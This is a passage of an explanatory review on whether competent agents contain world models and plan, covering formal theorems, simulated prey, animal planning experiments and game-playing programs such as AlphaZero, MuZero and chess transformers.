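*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two assumptions, that the agent sees the whole state and that it never acts at random. For random policies in a fully observed world, the proof requires $\delta$ to be below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin for its first step would have at least half the best chance of success on the door goals without revealing anything about the door. Randomness also raises the largest possible error in the estimate, from about 0.07 to 0.12 with 50 attempts, $\delta = 0.1$ and a true probability of 0.5.

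The original proof uses goals that can combine a vast number of sequences. Cifuentes shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough. Richens and colleagues used such goals in their experiment, for instance asking whether an agent would rather try for ten successes in a row or for some number of failures in a row. With the door above, ten successes are slightly more likely than three failures but less likely than two, so the agent's choices again show that the probability is near 0.7.

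These results support a connection between general competence and knowledge of the world, but the goals in the proofs are nearly direct questions about probabilities. An animal that wants only food could do very well without being able to answer them. The theorems also assume that the world's rules never change, so they don't cover what happens when someone shuts the door between B and E. Richens and colleagues show that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than achieving new goals in the same environment, because predicting the next state doesn't always require knowing which of two simultaneous changes caused the other.

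### A model without a search

Richens and colleagues state that they prove that the agent's policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. A lookup table illustrates the difference. For the door that opens on 70% of pushes, an engineer could write a table with eleven lines, one for each $k$ from 0 to 10, that gives "right" up to 6 and "left" from 7. An observer can recover the 0.7 from this table in the same way as from a planner, but the observer does the predicting, not the table.

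The same objection applies to any theorem that relies on behaviour alone. A table that lists what a planner does after every possible history and for every goal has the same policy as the planner, so it passes every performance test that the planner passes. A proof that uses only those tests therefore cannot show that a system searches.

Wentworth's *agent-like structure problem* is the question of whether a system that behaves like an agent must be built like one, with a world model and a planning process. A discussion of the problem produced a less artificial counterexample than the table. A computer sends out robots that follow simple fixed rules, such as going to a certain place, collecting a resource and building something. Each day it keeps the designs that collected the most and makes more robots like them. No robot has a world model or makes plans, yet the system keeps getting better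 at collecting the resource. If there is a model or a planning process, it is spread across the computer, the robots and the places where they work.

The computer could instead use video of the robots to train a predictor of how well a new design would do, and then search for designs with good predictions. This version clearly has a world model and plans with it. It should also improve faster, because it can reject some bad designs without building them. Both versions end up with robots that collect a lot, so we can't tell from their eventual success which version produced them. We might be able to tell from the number of failed robots along the way, which suggests that a theorem about structure should take into account the resources a system uses as well as what it achieves.

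### Would limits on size, computation or data help?

The obvious way to exclude tables is to limit the system's size, since the number of lines in a table grows so quickly with the number of situations. Wentworth's repaired theorem already limits how much the regulator can remember. But a small system that contains a world model still doesn't have to search. In the door example, it could store the number 0.7 and step left whenever $k$ is at least 0.7 times the number of pushes. This rule replaces the tables for every number of pushes and gives the best answer or close to it. The system uses knowledge of the world but never computes what would happen after either step.

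Limits on data would help in a different way, because if a system succeeds at goals that it never practised and that are too numerous to store, its answers must be derived from a smaller set of facts. However, those facts may not come from the system's own experience, and the derivation may have happened outside it. Evolution may have supplied a good rule, or an engineer may have used a planner to work one out, as with the controller that finds a green block in any arrangement. A theorem would therefore have to include the data and computation used to make the system. Otherwise, it would attribute to the finished system a derivation that was done elsewhere.

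Limits on computation can favor search or count against it, since search saves memory but takes time. On a standard assumption, the theorem about 3SAT implies that a small system that always succeeds at certain planning problems must take a long time over some choices. But it could spend that time on a calculation other than comparing the consequences of its actions. Even for the hash game, nobody has proved that trying numbers one by one is the best method.

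A combination of these limits might exclude tables, ready-made rules and slow trial and error, but there seems to be no published proof that any realistic combination does so and leaves only systems that plan. Such a proof would also need a definition of search that could be applied to the internals of an unfamiliar system. One useful test is to change a single stored fact, such as whether a door is open. In a planner, every choice that depends on the door should change, whereas changing one line of a table alters only one response. The rule for the sticking door would also pass this test, so one would also have to find the predicted consequences of different actions inside the system and show that its choice depends on them, as researchers have tried to do with trained networks.

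## Simulated and living animals

An observer cannot tell from behaviour alone whether an animal is planning or looking up the same actions in a table. This is less of a problem in simulations, because researchers build the animals and know which ones plan. In *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, Mugan and MacIver (2020) built prey that planned and prey that repeated routes that had worked before, and sent both past the same predator.

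### Planners and route-followers

The prey lives on a grid of 15 by 15 cells. It starts in the middle of one edge and has to reach safety in the middle of the opposite edge, which takes at least 14 moves. The predator starts at a random place and is on average one and a half times as fast as the prey. Three times out of four it heads for the prey, or for a place where the prey might be hiding. Otherwise it moves at random, unless the prey is within reach.

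Before each move, the planning prey simulates sequences of its own moves and the predator's responses. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many continuations and explores the promising ones more. It can simulate up to 5,000 situations per move, about enough to examine every sequence six moves ahead. When the predator is out of sight, the prey keeps track of where the predator could be and plans for a sample of those places.

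The other prey acts from habit. It has a library of complete routes, which Mugan and MacIver filled with the planner's successful escapes in the same terrain. It picks one, favouring those that have led to safety before, and follows it to the end whatever the predator does.

In the first experiment the grid was empty, like open water, and the prey could see between one and five cells ahead. Prey that saw further survived more often and benefited more from extra planning. But even the best survived only about one time in ten, and habit did about as well as planning at every visual range. Nearly all the successful routes ran along the edges. MacIver says in Northwestern Engineering's *Hunting in Savanna-like Landscapes May Have Poured Jet Fuel on Brain Evolution* (2020) that in open water "you just need to run in the opposite direction and hope for the best".

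In the second experiment, the prey could see as far as obstacles allowed. Mugan and MacIver generated 20 random terrains at each of ten levels of clutter. Planning did significantly better than habit only at the middle levels, where obstacles covered roughly 8 to 15% of the grid. Survival was also highest at those levels, though on average most prey still died.

With few obstacles, the prey has nowhere to hide, and the best route hardly depends on what the predator does. With many obstacles, only one or two routes remain, and the prey cannot see far enough to choose well between them. With an intermediate number, each step can hide or expose the prey, and the best step depends on where the predator is. Prey that planned waited behind obstacles, moved back and forth to stay hidden, and lured the predator to one side before escaping on the other. Prey following a route chosen in advance cannot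 do this, because the route was chosen for working against a predator that moved differently.

The planner also needed to see far to have an advantage. In the terrains with the most varied escape routes, a planner limited to seeing five cells or fewer did no better than a habit-driven prey with unlimited sight.

Animals can see roughly a hundred times further in air than in water, so Mugan and MacIver suggest that planning became more valuable when vertebrates moved onto land about 380 million years ago. They compared the pattern of gaps between obstacles in their simulated grids with the pattern in real habitats. Planning had a significant advantage only in the grids that resembled land. The comparison is loose because land and water habitats overlap on this measure, which captures only one feature of a habitat.

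### What the prey were given

Mugan and MacIver gave the prey a perfect map of the terrain and an accurate model of how the predator chose its moves, in order to separate the value of planning from the difficulty of learning. A prey with a faulty map would base many of its decisions on the map's errors, and it could learn little from a mistake that killed it. The simulation therefore shows the value of planning when the prey's model has almost no errors, but not how much of the advantage would remain if the prey had to learn about predators from a few narrow escapes.

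The prey also had unlimited time to plan, because the predator waited for it to finish. A single trial in cluttered terrain took about two hours of computing, and the whole study would have taken a single PC about 35 years. Mugan and MacIver accept that no animal could plan this way. They expect their planner to give an upper bound on what animals could achieve with methods that need less computation, such as planning a few subgoals and reaching each by routine.

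The habit-driven prey also had an unearned advantage, since its routes came from the planner. But it was a weak competitor because it followed a fixed sequence of moves, and a preset policy can respond to the predator without predicting anything. For one terrain, a table with a line for every combination of prey and predator positions would need at most 225 × 225 = 50,625 lines, plus some way of remembering a predator that had gone out of sight. A few rules, such as "keep the nearest obstacle between you and the predator", might replace much of the table. Mugan and MacIver did not test prey of this kind. Their results show that planning beats a fixed sequence of moves when an opponent is unpredictable, but part of that advantage may come from watching the opponent.

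Planning was also unnecessary most of the time. In *Arbitrating between planning and habit in naturalistic environments*, Mugan and MacIver (2019) simulated a prey that switched between planning and habit. The prey scored each cell by how many neighbours it had and how well connected those neighbours were. It followed a stored route through poorly connected areas, such as those along walls, and began planning when the route was about to lead into the open. In terrain with both kinds of area, this hybrid clearly outperformed pure habit. It acted from habit 75 to 85% of the time, yet its survival rate was only 9% below that of prey that always planned, a difference that was not statistically significant.

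This supports the earlier suggestion that a hybrid may win a competition between planners and creatures of habit. However, the researchers gave the prey the switching rule and the map needed to apply it, so the prey did not have to discover when planning was worthwhile.

### When learning beats inheritance

Biologists have worked for longer on the related question of when an animal should learn and when it should rely on an inherited response. A 1991 model by David Stephens distinguishes change between generations from change within a single life. The invented example below shows why both matter.

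Suppose an animal lives for ten days and each day chooses between two foods, only one of which is nourishing. An animal with an inherited preference always eats the food that nourished its ancestors. An animal that learns picks at random on the first day and afterwards eats whichever food was nourishing the day before.

| When the nourishing food changes | Good days with an inherited preference | Good days with learning |
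|---|---|---|
| Never | 10 | 9.5 |
| At random between generations | 5 | 9.5 |
| At random every day | 5 | 5 |

Learning is an advantage only in the middle row, where the species' past is a poor guide but the animal's own past is a good one. In the bottom row nothing helps, and an animal that learns does worse if learning uses any energy.

Slimane Dridi and Laurent Lehmann have since argued that learning can also evolve in an environment that doesn't change between generations, if it is complex enough. Genes cannot carry a separate response to every stimulus an animal might meet. An animal can learn the responses it needs if it meets each stimulus often enough for the learning to be useful.

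These models explain why animals learn, but trial and error would do as well as planning in all of them. Planning has an advantage when the best action changes too quickly for trial and error to follow, or when a situation comes only once in a lifetime. Even then, the facts the planner relies on must change slowly. The simulated predator met both conditions, because its position changed at every step while its way of hunting never did. If its way of hunting had also changed at random, the planner would have been in the same position as the learner in the bottom row.

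In *The Descent of Preferences*, Spurrett (2018) makes a similar argument about an ability that falls short of planning. Some animals represent how valuable different actions or outcomes are, which helps them choose between, for example, drinking now and avoiding a predator near the water. Spurrett expects selection to favour this ability when the environment varies in ways that matter to the animal and the animal can do many things with different drawbacks and benefits. An animal that can do only one thing gains nothing from ranking its options and, by the same reasoning, would gain nothing from planning.

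Spurrett adds that animals should represent values completely and consistently if efficiency were all that mattered, but none do. The machinery for representing values takes resources, and evolution can only select from the designs available. These limits should apply at least as strongly to planning, which needs predictions as well as values.

### Two ways of choosing in one brain

Many animals seem able to act both from habit and from knowledge of consequences. Psychologists test for this with *devaluation* experiments. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then makes the food unattractive, for instance by making the rat ill after it eats some away from the lever. The rat is then given the lever again, but pressing it no longer delivers food, so the rat cannot learn during the test that pressing now leads to something bad.

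If the rat has only a stored value for pressing the lever, it should press as before. If it knows which food the lever delivers, it can combine that knowledge with its new dislike of the food and press less. In experiments by Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson in the early 1980s, rats with moderate training pressed less, while rats with much more training tended to keep pressing.

The moderately trained rats must have known something about consequences, but they may not have searched through alternatives. An agent using the successor representation described earlier would also pass this test, because changing the food's value immediately changes the value of pressing. Shutting a door is a harder test because it makes the stored predictions wrong.

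In 2005 Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed an explanation for the shift from knowledge to habit. In their theory, the brain has a model-based system and a model-free one. Each estimates how uncertain its values are, and the less uncertain system controls behavior. Early in training, the model-based system makes better use of a few observations by combining them into predictions. After long training, the model-free values are accurate too, while errors and shortcuts in the model-based system's search still limit the accuracy of its values.

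In the five rooms, the theory predicts that an animal will plan its first trips to the food and later walk there out of habit. If someone shuts a door, the habit's values should become uncertain again, and the animal should plan again. The simulated prey that planned only in the open fits this idea, since the stored routes were least reliable there.

Another way to divide the work between planning and habit is plan-until-habit, a scheme that Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues describe in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*. In this scheme, a person searches a few steps ahead and then uses habitual values to judge the situations reached. How far they search depends on whether the likely improvement in the decision is worth the extra time. The scheme reproduces the effect of time pressure on how far ahead people plan, and their gradual shift towards habit with practice.

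Planning earns hardly any more reward than not planning in the *two-step task*, the most influential experiment on the subject. A person first chooses between two options. Each option usually leads to its own second stage but occasionally leads to the other one, and another choice there may bring a reward. The chances of reward drift slowly. A planner takes into account whether it reached a reward by the usual transition or a rare one, while a simple model-free learner repeats any first choice that led to a reward.

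Suppose the best option at one second stage pays off 60% of the time and the best option at the other 50%, and each first choice leads to its usual second stage 70% of the time. Someone who always makes the right first choice is rewarded in 57% of trials, and someone who always makes the wrong one in 53%. Always choosing correctly therefore gains only two percentage points over tossing a coin, or four extra rewards in 200 trials. In practice the gain is smaller, because a person needs many trials to notice the difference between 60% and 50%.

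Wouter Kool, Fiery Cushman and Samuel Gershman pointed out in 2016 that features like these largely remove the advantage of planning. They designed a version of the task in which the first choice determined the second stage with certainty, the rewards were points, which gave more information than a win or loss, and the rewards changed faster. Model-based control then earned more, and people used it more. This is good evidence that people plan more when planning is worth more. Weak planning in the original task therefore does not show that people are poor planners, since they had little reason to plan.

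Behaviour in the two-step task is also hard to interpret. Kuperwajs and colleagues note that more sophisticated model-free learning can look like planning, and that planning with wrong assumptions about the task can look model-free.

Recordings from the brain give more direct evidence. A rat's hippocampus contains *place cells*, each of which is active when the rat is in a particular place. When a rat pauses at a fork in a maze, the cells for places further along become active in order, first down one path and then down another. These sequences closely match where the rat goes next.

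The sequences might merely reflect a choice the rat made by other means. Kevin Miller and colleagues addressed this in 2017 by temporarily silencing the hippocampus of rats doing a version of the two-step task. The rats' choices then showed less planning. Together, these findings are good evidence that rats plan in the narrow sense, at least over short distances in places they know.

### Ravens, apes and scrub jays

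A stronger claim is that some animals prepare for events hours ahead. In a 2006 study by Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call, bonobos and orangutans learned to use a particular tool to get a reward from an apparatus. The researchers then blocked access to the apparatus and let the apes choose between that tool and three useless objects. The apes had to wait in another room for an hour, or overnight, before they could use what they had taken. They chose the right tool more often than would be expected by chance.

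Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath reported similar results for ravens in 2017. The ravens chose a stone that would operate an apparatus, or a bottle cap that they could trade to a person for food, and used it 15 minutes or 17 hours later. They usually chose these objects even when a small piece of food was available immediately.

Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, simulated both studies with a learner that cannot imagine the future at all. It keeps one number for how good it is to do something with an object, and another for how good it is to encounter the object. If $w_S$ is the learned value of encountering $S$, and $S'$ is what the animal encounters next, then

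$$\Delta w_S = \alpha\,(u_{S'} + w_{S'} - w_S),$$

where $u_{S'}$ is the inborn value of $S'$ and $\alpha$ is the speed of learning. The value of an action follows the same rule.

Lind set $\alpha$ to 0.2 and the value of the large reward to 6. Ignoring a small cost for each action, the apparatus has a value of 1.2 after the first successful trial, while the stone still has none. On the second trial the stone leads to the apparatus, which now has value, so the stone's value rises to 0.24. After enough trials the stone's value is nearly as high as the food's. A raven that learns like this takes the stone because it has come to like stones, just as the animal in the five rooms came to prefer the exit to B.

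Five hundred simulated animals of each kind went through roughly the same training and tests as the real ones. They chose the right objects much more often than chance, and the simulated ravens passed over the small reward because the stone or cap had become worth more to them. The simulated ravens also scored higher than the simulated apes, as the real ravens had, because they had more training and had learned beforehand that the other objects were useless. A simpler learner, in which objects could not acquire value, failed the tests.

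The simulations did not match the animals perfectly. The simulated ravens did worse with the stone than the real ones, which Lind attributes to the real birds' long experience with people and objects. The fit was worst in the apes' final experiment, where apes were rewarded for bringing the tool back but did not have to use it. Two new apes brought it back in only 2 of 16 trials, fewer than the simulation predicted. An exact comparison was impossible because Lind did not know what values the animals had started with.

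Lind rightly concludes only that associative learning could account for the results. The animals may still have planned, but these experiments cannot show that they did, because the right choice kept earning rewards throughout the tests. Osvath and Kabadayi define flexible planning as making decisions about futures beyond what the animal can currently sense, in areas for which evolution has not specially prepared it. Lind's learner meets that definition without predicting the outcome of any action, so the definition is much broader than the one used in this report.

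Lind also cites programs that beat people at Go and chess as evidence of the power of associative learning. Those programs search as well as learn, so they are better evidence for systems that combine the two.

The evidence for chimpanzees has a similar weakness. *Great apes can defer exchange* describes chimpanzees and orangutans that kept a token and exchanged it for food after a considerable delay, which an earlier study had found them unable to do. According to the paper, the apes may have taken the token only because trainers had often rewarded them for doing so, and then handed it over out of a separate habit.

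Caroline Raby and colleagues reported in 2007 that scrub jays stored nuts in the compartment where they had learned to expect no breakfast. But these birds specialise in storing food, and critics have suggested that specialised memory explains such results. Evolution may have given the jays a good rule for where to hide food, in which case they may prepare for the future without predicting it. Lind did not simulate the jay experiments, so associative learning remains an untested explanation for them.

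Some abilities of birds are harder to explain by association alone. The review *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* cites chicks that go around a barrier by first moving away from the object they want. They do this without earlier experience of the problem, so the ability does not come from trial and error. It could still be an inherited routine, though. Success on a problem that neither training nor ancestry could have prepared the animal for would be better evidence of planning. Lind recommends tests that give no rewards, as in the devaluation experiments. For example, researchers could show a raven that the apparatus no longer accepts stones, then check whether it stops choosing them before trying one and failing.

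### Plans that people learn from each other

People make plans that cover months or years, but they may not work them out for themselves. The essay *Social agency*, written in 2023 and published in 2026, argues that human long-term planning consists mostly of behaviours learned from others. Someone who compares universities near the end of school may be doing what people of that age are expected to do, without calculating how each choice would affect the rest of their life.

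The main reason given is that the brain would find it hard to learn long-term planning from results. If someone orders a cake a week in advance, the pleasure comes so long after the decision that the brain can hardly link it to the action that caused it. Cultures, by contrast, have had thousands of years in which people copied those who did well. Many human plans would then come from selection and imitation, and a person could carry one out without planning in the narrow sense.

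Much of the essay's evidence is introspection, which is a poor guide to how the brain computes. The essay also presents its account as simpler because it has no separate planning process, but experiments suggest that people have one. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe a task in which people traced the most rewarding path through a lattice of disks scrolling down a screen. Their choices were consistent with looking several steps ahead, and probably no one had taught them what to do in that task.

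A reader of the copy on Schmied's Substack objected that a person locked in a room with a pack of cards and the rules of solitaire would get better at the game. That shows people can learn without others, though they could improve by trial and error.

Neither objection applies to the claim about plans that cover years, since the disk task takes seconds. The essay says it would be absurd to deny that people can imagine having a job they want and work backwards from it. The most plausible reading is that people get most of their long plans from others and use prediction to choose between them, adapt them and fill in the details. A planner then doesn't have to learn the distant consequences of its actions in a single lifetime. This also means that human planning succeeds partly because a population tries many plans and copies the good ones.

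### Life without planning

The most obvious evidence against the thesis is that most living things thrive without appearing to plan. Yinon Bar-On and colleagues estimated in 2018 that plants make up about four fifths of the mass of life on Earth, and animals less than one per cent. Plants can be sensitive to experience. In an experiment Spurrett mentions, a neutral cue that had predicted light came to influence which way plants grew, but this looks like simple conditioning at most. Bacteria find food by feedback control, swimming on while conditions improve and turning in a random direction when they do not.

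Trees and other organisms that do not plan succeed partly because they rarely compete with planners for the same things. A tree loses nothing when a rat chooses a better route. The success of trees therefore doesn't show that a planner would do worse at a task where prediction helps, only that there are many ways to survive in which prediction helps too little to matter. A plant that cannot move away from a fire gains little by foreseeing it.

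When planners and non-planners compete directly, either can win. People eradicated smallpox by planning vaccination campaigns, but bacteria keep evolving resistance to the drugs that people design. Suppose one bacterium in a hundred million happens to have a mutation that protects it from a new drug. A population of a billion then contains about ten protected cells, and if these divide every half hour, there will be a billion again in about 13 hours. The population can survive without predicting the drug because it already contains so many variants that a few are protected.

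An animal that breeds every 20 years and has few offspring cannot rely on selection across generations in place of planning. Ten generations take 200 years, and a small population may not contain the right variant. Short generations and large numbers can substitute for planning as long as enough of the population survives each change, though most individuals in the lineage fare very badly.

Planning also has to be worth the food it uses. The human brain is about 2% of the body's mass and uses about 20% of its energy at rest, though much of that energy supports functions other than planning. Suppose the tissue needed for planning reduces an animal's offspring by 2%. If new dangers kill 3% of animals before they breed and planning saves half of those, survival rises from 97% to 98.5%. That is an improvement of about 1.5%, so planners leave fewer offspring than non-planners. If new dangers kill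 10%, survival rises from 90% to 95%, an improvement of about 5.6%, and planners leave more.

Speed also limits planning. A fish in murky water may see a predator only when it is about a second away. Kuperwajs and colleagues report that in humans, brain activity that seems to represent successive steps of a simulation has gaps of 40 to 200 milliseconds between steps, while a slower kind of simulation takes about 800 milliseconds per state. Even at the faster rate, imagining a single six-step path takes between a quarter of a second and just over a second, so the fish would have no time to compare many alternatives. Many fish instead have a large nerve cell, the Mauthner cell, that triggers a very fast escape movement. On land, an animal may have a hundred times as long to decide and could compare dozens of paths.

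Reptiles show that good visibility and suitable terrain are not enough for an animal to plan. They have lived in the same habitats as mammals and birds, and many see well, but there is little evidence that they plan. Mugan and MacIver suggest that researchers may not have looked hard enough, that reptiles may be too close to the ground to see over the grass, or that planning may require more computation than a reptile's brain can provide. Among animals heavier than about a kilogram, warm-blooded ones have brains 10 to 40 times as large relative to their bodies as cold-blooded ones do, and warm neurons work faster.

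Jumping spiders complicate this last explanation. They are cold-blooded and have tiny brains, yet they show evidence of planning while they stalk other spiders. They also have unusually sharp eyesight, and their prey usually sits still in its web, so the spider has time to work out a route, and the route remains correct while the spider walks it. Planning may therefore be practical even for a very small animal if the problem is narrow enough.

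## Experiments that add, remove or vary search in game-playing and learning agents

Researchers can switch off the search in a game-playing program and leave its trained network unchanged, whereas nobody can remove a raven's ability to plan without changing the rest of the bird. Researchers can also vary the amount of search, replace a learned world model with an exact one, or change the game. These experiments come closest to testing the performance claim directly.

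Experiments that remove search from an agent trained with it are biased in favour of search. The agent's network was not trained to play without search, so it may play worse alone than a network built to play alone. A fair comparison also needs such networks, and researchers have built some strong ones for chess.

### Tree search with a learned value function

A tree search builds up a tree of possible futures, starting from the present position. A trained network supplies two kinds of guess about each position. Its policy gives each move a probability of being the right one, and its value function estimates the chance of winning. AlphaZero and its successors repeat four steps, which together make one simulation:

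1. The program goes down the tree from the present position, picking the move with the highest score at each point.
2. When it reaches a move it has not tried, it uses its world model to predict the resulting position and adds that position to the tree.
3. The value function estimates the chance of winning from there, so the program does not have to play the game out.
4. The program uses this estimate to update the average for every move on the path.

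A simple version of the score for a move $a$ is

$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N(a)}.$$

$Q(a)$ is the average value found so far after move $a$, and $P(a)$ is the probability the policy gives it. $N(a)$ is the number of simulations that have tried the move, $N$ is the total for all moves in that position, and $c$ sets how much the program explores. After a fixed number of simulations, the program usually plays the move it has tried most often.

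Suppose the policy gives move A a probability of 0.7 and move B 0.3. Let $c$ be 1, and let $Q$ be zero for an untried move. The program tries A, and the value function gives the new position 0.6. The next three simulations look further along the same line and find positions worth 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, so A's average drops to 0.25. A's score is now 0.53 and B's is 0.6, so the fifth simulation tries B. If B is worth 0.5, most of the following simulations will go there too, and the program will play B even though its policy gave A a higher probability.

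The search changed the policy's choice of move because the value function gave lower estimates for positions further ahead. This is an improvement only if those later estimates are more accurate than the first one. In chess they usually are, because within a few moves a threatened piece has either been captured or escaped.

### Chess with and without search

The rules of chess give a program an exact world model. Playing strength is measured in Elo points, and a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% against them, counting draws as half. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) held a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on the same principles, each with and without search. Each pair of players played 400 games.

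| Program | Policy network only | Value network only | 400 simulations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

On these ratings, each program with its search would score 93 or 94% against its own value network, and more against its own policy network. A value network can choose a move only by judging the position after each legal one, which is already planning one step ahead in the narrow sense. The table therefore understates the gap between planning and not planning if one reads only the last two columns. (The policy and value networks also learned different things, so the gap between the first two columns is not purely the effect of one step of lookahead.)

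Better training can make up for a missing search. Leela's value network alone was only 52 points weaker than AlphaZero with 400 simulations.

Ruoss and colleagues also built a network to play chess without search. They had Stockfish 16, a very strong program that searches, assess every legal move in every position from ten million human games, spending a twentieth of a second on each move. This took the equivalent of 24 years on a single processor and produced about 15 billion assessments. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the assessments. The largest version had 270 million weights and played the move with the highest predicted assessment.

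The network reached a rating of 2895, grandmaster level, in fast games against people on the website Lichess. It also solved 95.4% of a set of chess puzzles, almost the same as AlphaZero with search. Fewer than 2% of the puzzle positions had appeared in its training data, so it had not memorised the answers. In the tournament, however, it was rated 2299, 412 points below the version of Stockfish used to train it. Ruoss and colleagues could not say whether a larger network would close this gap.

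This is amortised optimisation on a huge scale. Stockfish did the searching in advance, and the network stored a summary of the results that also worked for new positions of the same general kind. (Whether such a network carries out some sort of search internally is a separate question.)

In winning positions, the network rated a forced mate in three moves and one in five equally, at nearly 100%, and had no memory of which one it had begun. It could therefore switch back and forth between them and fail to win. To prevent this, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish, a program that searches, choose among the best moves when all of them looked winning, so the network's grandmaster rating includes a little help from search.

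Networks designed specifically for chess have since done better. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes one that found grandmaster Nigel Short's famous long king walk, and Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that networks of this design beat theirs at a similar size with less computation. A preset policy can evidently produce moves that make sense only as part of a long plan, at least in ordinary chess.

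### Boards that training left out

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network of the same size to copy Stockfish's best moves. They first removed from the training data every position with more pieces of one kind than a game starts with, such as three white queens, or with two bishops of one side on squares of the same colour. Such positions can arise only when a pawn reaches the far side and becomes another piece. The researchers then tested the network on these positions and on stranger ones.

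| Positions | Legal moves | Stockfish's first choice | One of Stockfish's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary games | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
| Extra pieces of one kind | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| Two bishops on the same colour | 97.6% | 30.6% | 50.5% |
| Shuffled starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
| Up to 15 knights and 4 rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

The network nearly always made legal moves, although nothing forced it to. It had learned how pieces move in a way that generalized to board positions that were not in its training data, which a table of responses could not do.

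The quality of its moves is harder to judge, because a player with three queens may have dozens of winning moves, and choosing one that Stockfish ranks twentieth does no harm. Puzzles are a better test because they have only one good answer. On puzzles with extra pieces or same-coloured bishops, the network found Stockfish's first choice 67.7% of the time, compared with 70.5% on ordinary puzzles, and the complete solution 54.7% of the time, compared with 58.8%. The true loss from this kind of novelty therefore seems small.

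The shuffled starting positions have only about 20 legal moves, so a random choice would be in the top ten about half the time. The network did far better than that. On the boards full of knights, where white has about sixty legal moves by a rough count, the network agreed with Stockfish about as often as a random choice would.

These percentages measure agreement with a program that searches, so they show how far a preset policy's performance fell but not how well a planner would have done. Mészáros and colleagues also had the network play whole games of Chess960, in which the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order, and of Horde, in which white has 36 pawns and no king. The network adapted somewhat but was weaker than the programs that search, though it came closer to matching human players on Lichess.

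Ordinary Stockfish could not play the Horde games because Black wins at Horde by capturing every white piece, and Stockfish is programmed only to pursue checkmate. The researchers instead used a version with the rules of chess variants built in. A planner can adapt to new rules without practice, but only if it is given those rules or can discover them.

### When the value function is wrong

A planner with an exact world model can still lose because of errors in its value function. In 2022 and 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to beat KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. The opponent learned to steer games towards large circular groups of stones that KataGo wrongly rated as safe. Letting KataGo search for longer made the attack less reliable but did not stop it. KataGo's search applied the rules of Go exactly, but it chose moves using a value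 function that rated losing positions as winning.

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) gave a more controlled demonstration in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, which studied MuZero, the DeepMind program that learns its own world model. One of their tasks was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a wrong push can make the puzzle impossible. After training MuZero, they replaced its learned model with an exact simulator and its usual search with *breadth-first search*, which examines every action at one depth before going deeper and ignores the policy's suggestions.

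Sokoban has five actions, so five simulations are enough to try each action once and take the one with the highest estimated value. This breadth-first search performed much worse than following the policy without any search, probably because the value function had learned mainly from positions that a good player reaches. Its estimates were less accurate after moves the policy would hardly ever make, and the search could select whichever of those moves had the most overestimated value.

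MuZero's usual search spends most of its simulations on moves to which the policy gives high probability, which keeps errors in the value function from leading it to bad moves. In a novel situation, however, the best move may have a low probability under the policy, so the search may never examine it. Searching without the policy's probabilities would remove that limit, but the choice of move could then be distorted by errors in the value function.

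### Search during training and search while acting

Most planners have to learn their world model, and MuZero is the best-studied example. It converts recent observations into a list of numbers, predicts how each action would change them, and uses the result to predict the reward, value and policy. It does not predict what the board or screen will look like. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits MuZero with showing that a model can be useful for planning without predicting observations.

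MuZero uses search in three ways. During training, search chooses the actions that determine what experience MuZero gets, and its results serve as examples for the policy to copy. After training, search chooses actions again. Hamrick and colleagues studied these uses separately in eight tasks, including Sokoban, Go on a small board, two Atari games and three that involve controlling simulated bodies. They scaled the scores so that an untrained network gets 0 and the complete MuZero gets 100.

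| Use of deep search | Median score |
|---|---|
| None (one step of lookahead in training) | 46.7 |
| Examples for the policy | 68.5 |
| Choosing actions in training | 66.7 |
| Both of these | 90.3 |
| Both, and choosing actions after training | 100 |

About four fifths of the improvement from deep search was therefore present when the trained agent acted without it. In most of these tasks, planning helped mainly by producing a better preset policy. The exceptions were Go and Acrobot (swinging up and balancing a jointed pendulum), where search after training helped considerably.

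Searching only two steps ahead during training was enough to learn a reasonable policy, even in Sokoban and Go. Searching further ahead helped in some tasks, including those two, but hurt performance in a small version of Pac-Man.

More search after training could also lower scores. When Hamrick and colleagues let trained agents use 625 simulations per move, many more than in training, the median score was 4.7 points lower than with the usual number. With an exact simulator in place of the learned model, the extra search raised the median score, but only by about 2 points. The gain was much larger in one Atari game, Ms. Pacman, where the score more than doubled. However, some of that gain came from extra information, because the simulator tracked when the ghosts would stop being edible, which the agent could not see.

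All these tests used tasks like the ones in training. The researchers also trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in the small Pac-Man game, then tested them in a maze with a different kind of layout. With the learned model, search helped very slightly up to 125 simulations per move, and performance dropped sharply beyond that. With the exact simulator, search helped more, especially for agents that had seen few mazes, and performance dropped only at 3,125 simulations. Even with this simulator, the agents did far worse than one trained on the new kind of maze.

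Since the simulator made no errors, the remaining shortfall must have come from the policy and value function or from the limits of the search. The conclusion Hamrick and colleagues draw is difficult for advocates of planning. Search needs more than a good model to make up for a policy and value function that do not carry over to a new situation, and if they do carry over, it is unclear whether the agent needs a model at all.

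This may be too pessimistic about planning in general, because it depends on search being shallow compared with the task. A Pac-Man player has to rely on a value function because it cannot search to the end of the game, but the animal in the five rooms can search all the way to the food and doesn't need one.

### New levels and new tasks

In *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) compared MuZero with a model-free Q-learning agent that was otherwise as similar as possible. They distinguished between new levels of a known game, where the layout and appearance change but walls still block movement and coins still give reward, and new tasks in a known world, where the reward changes.

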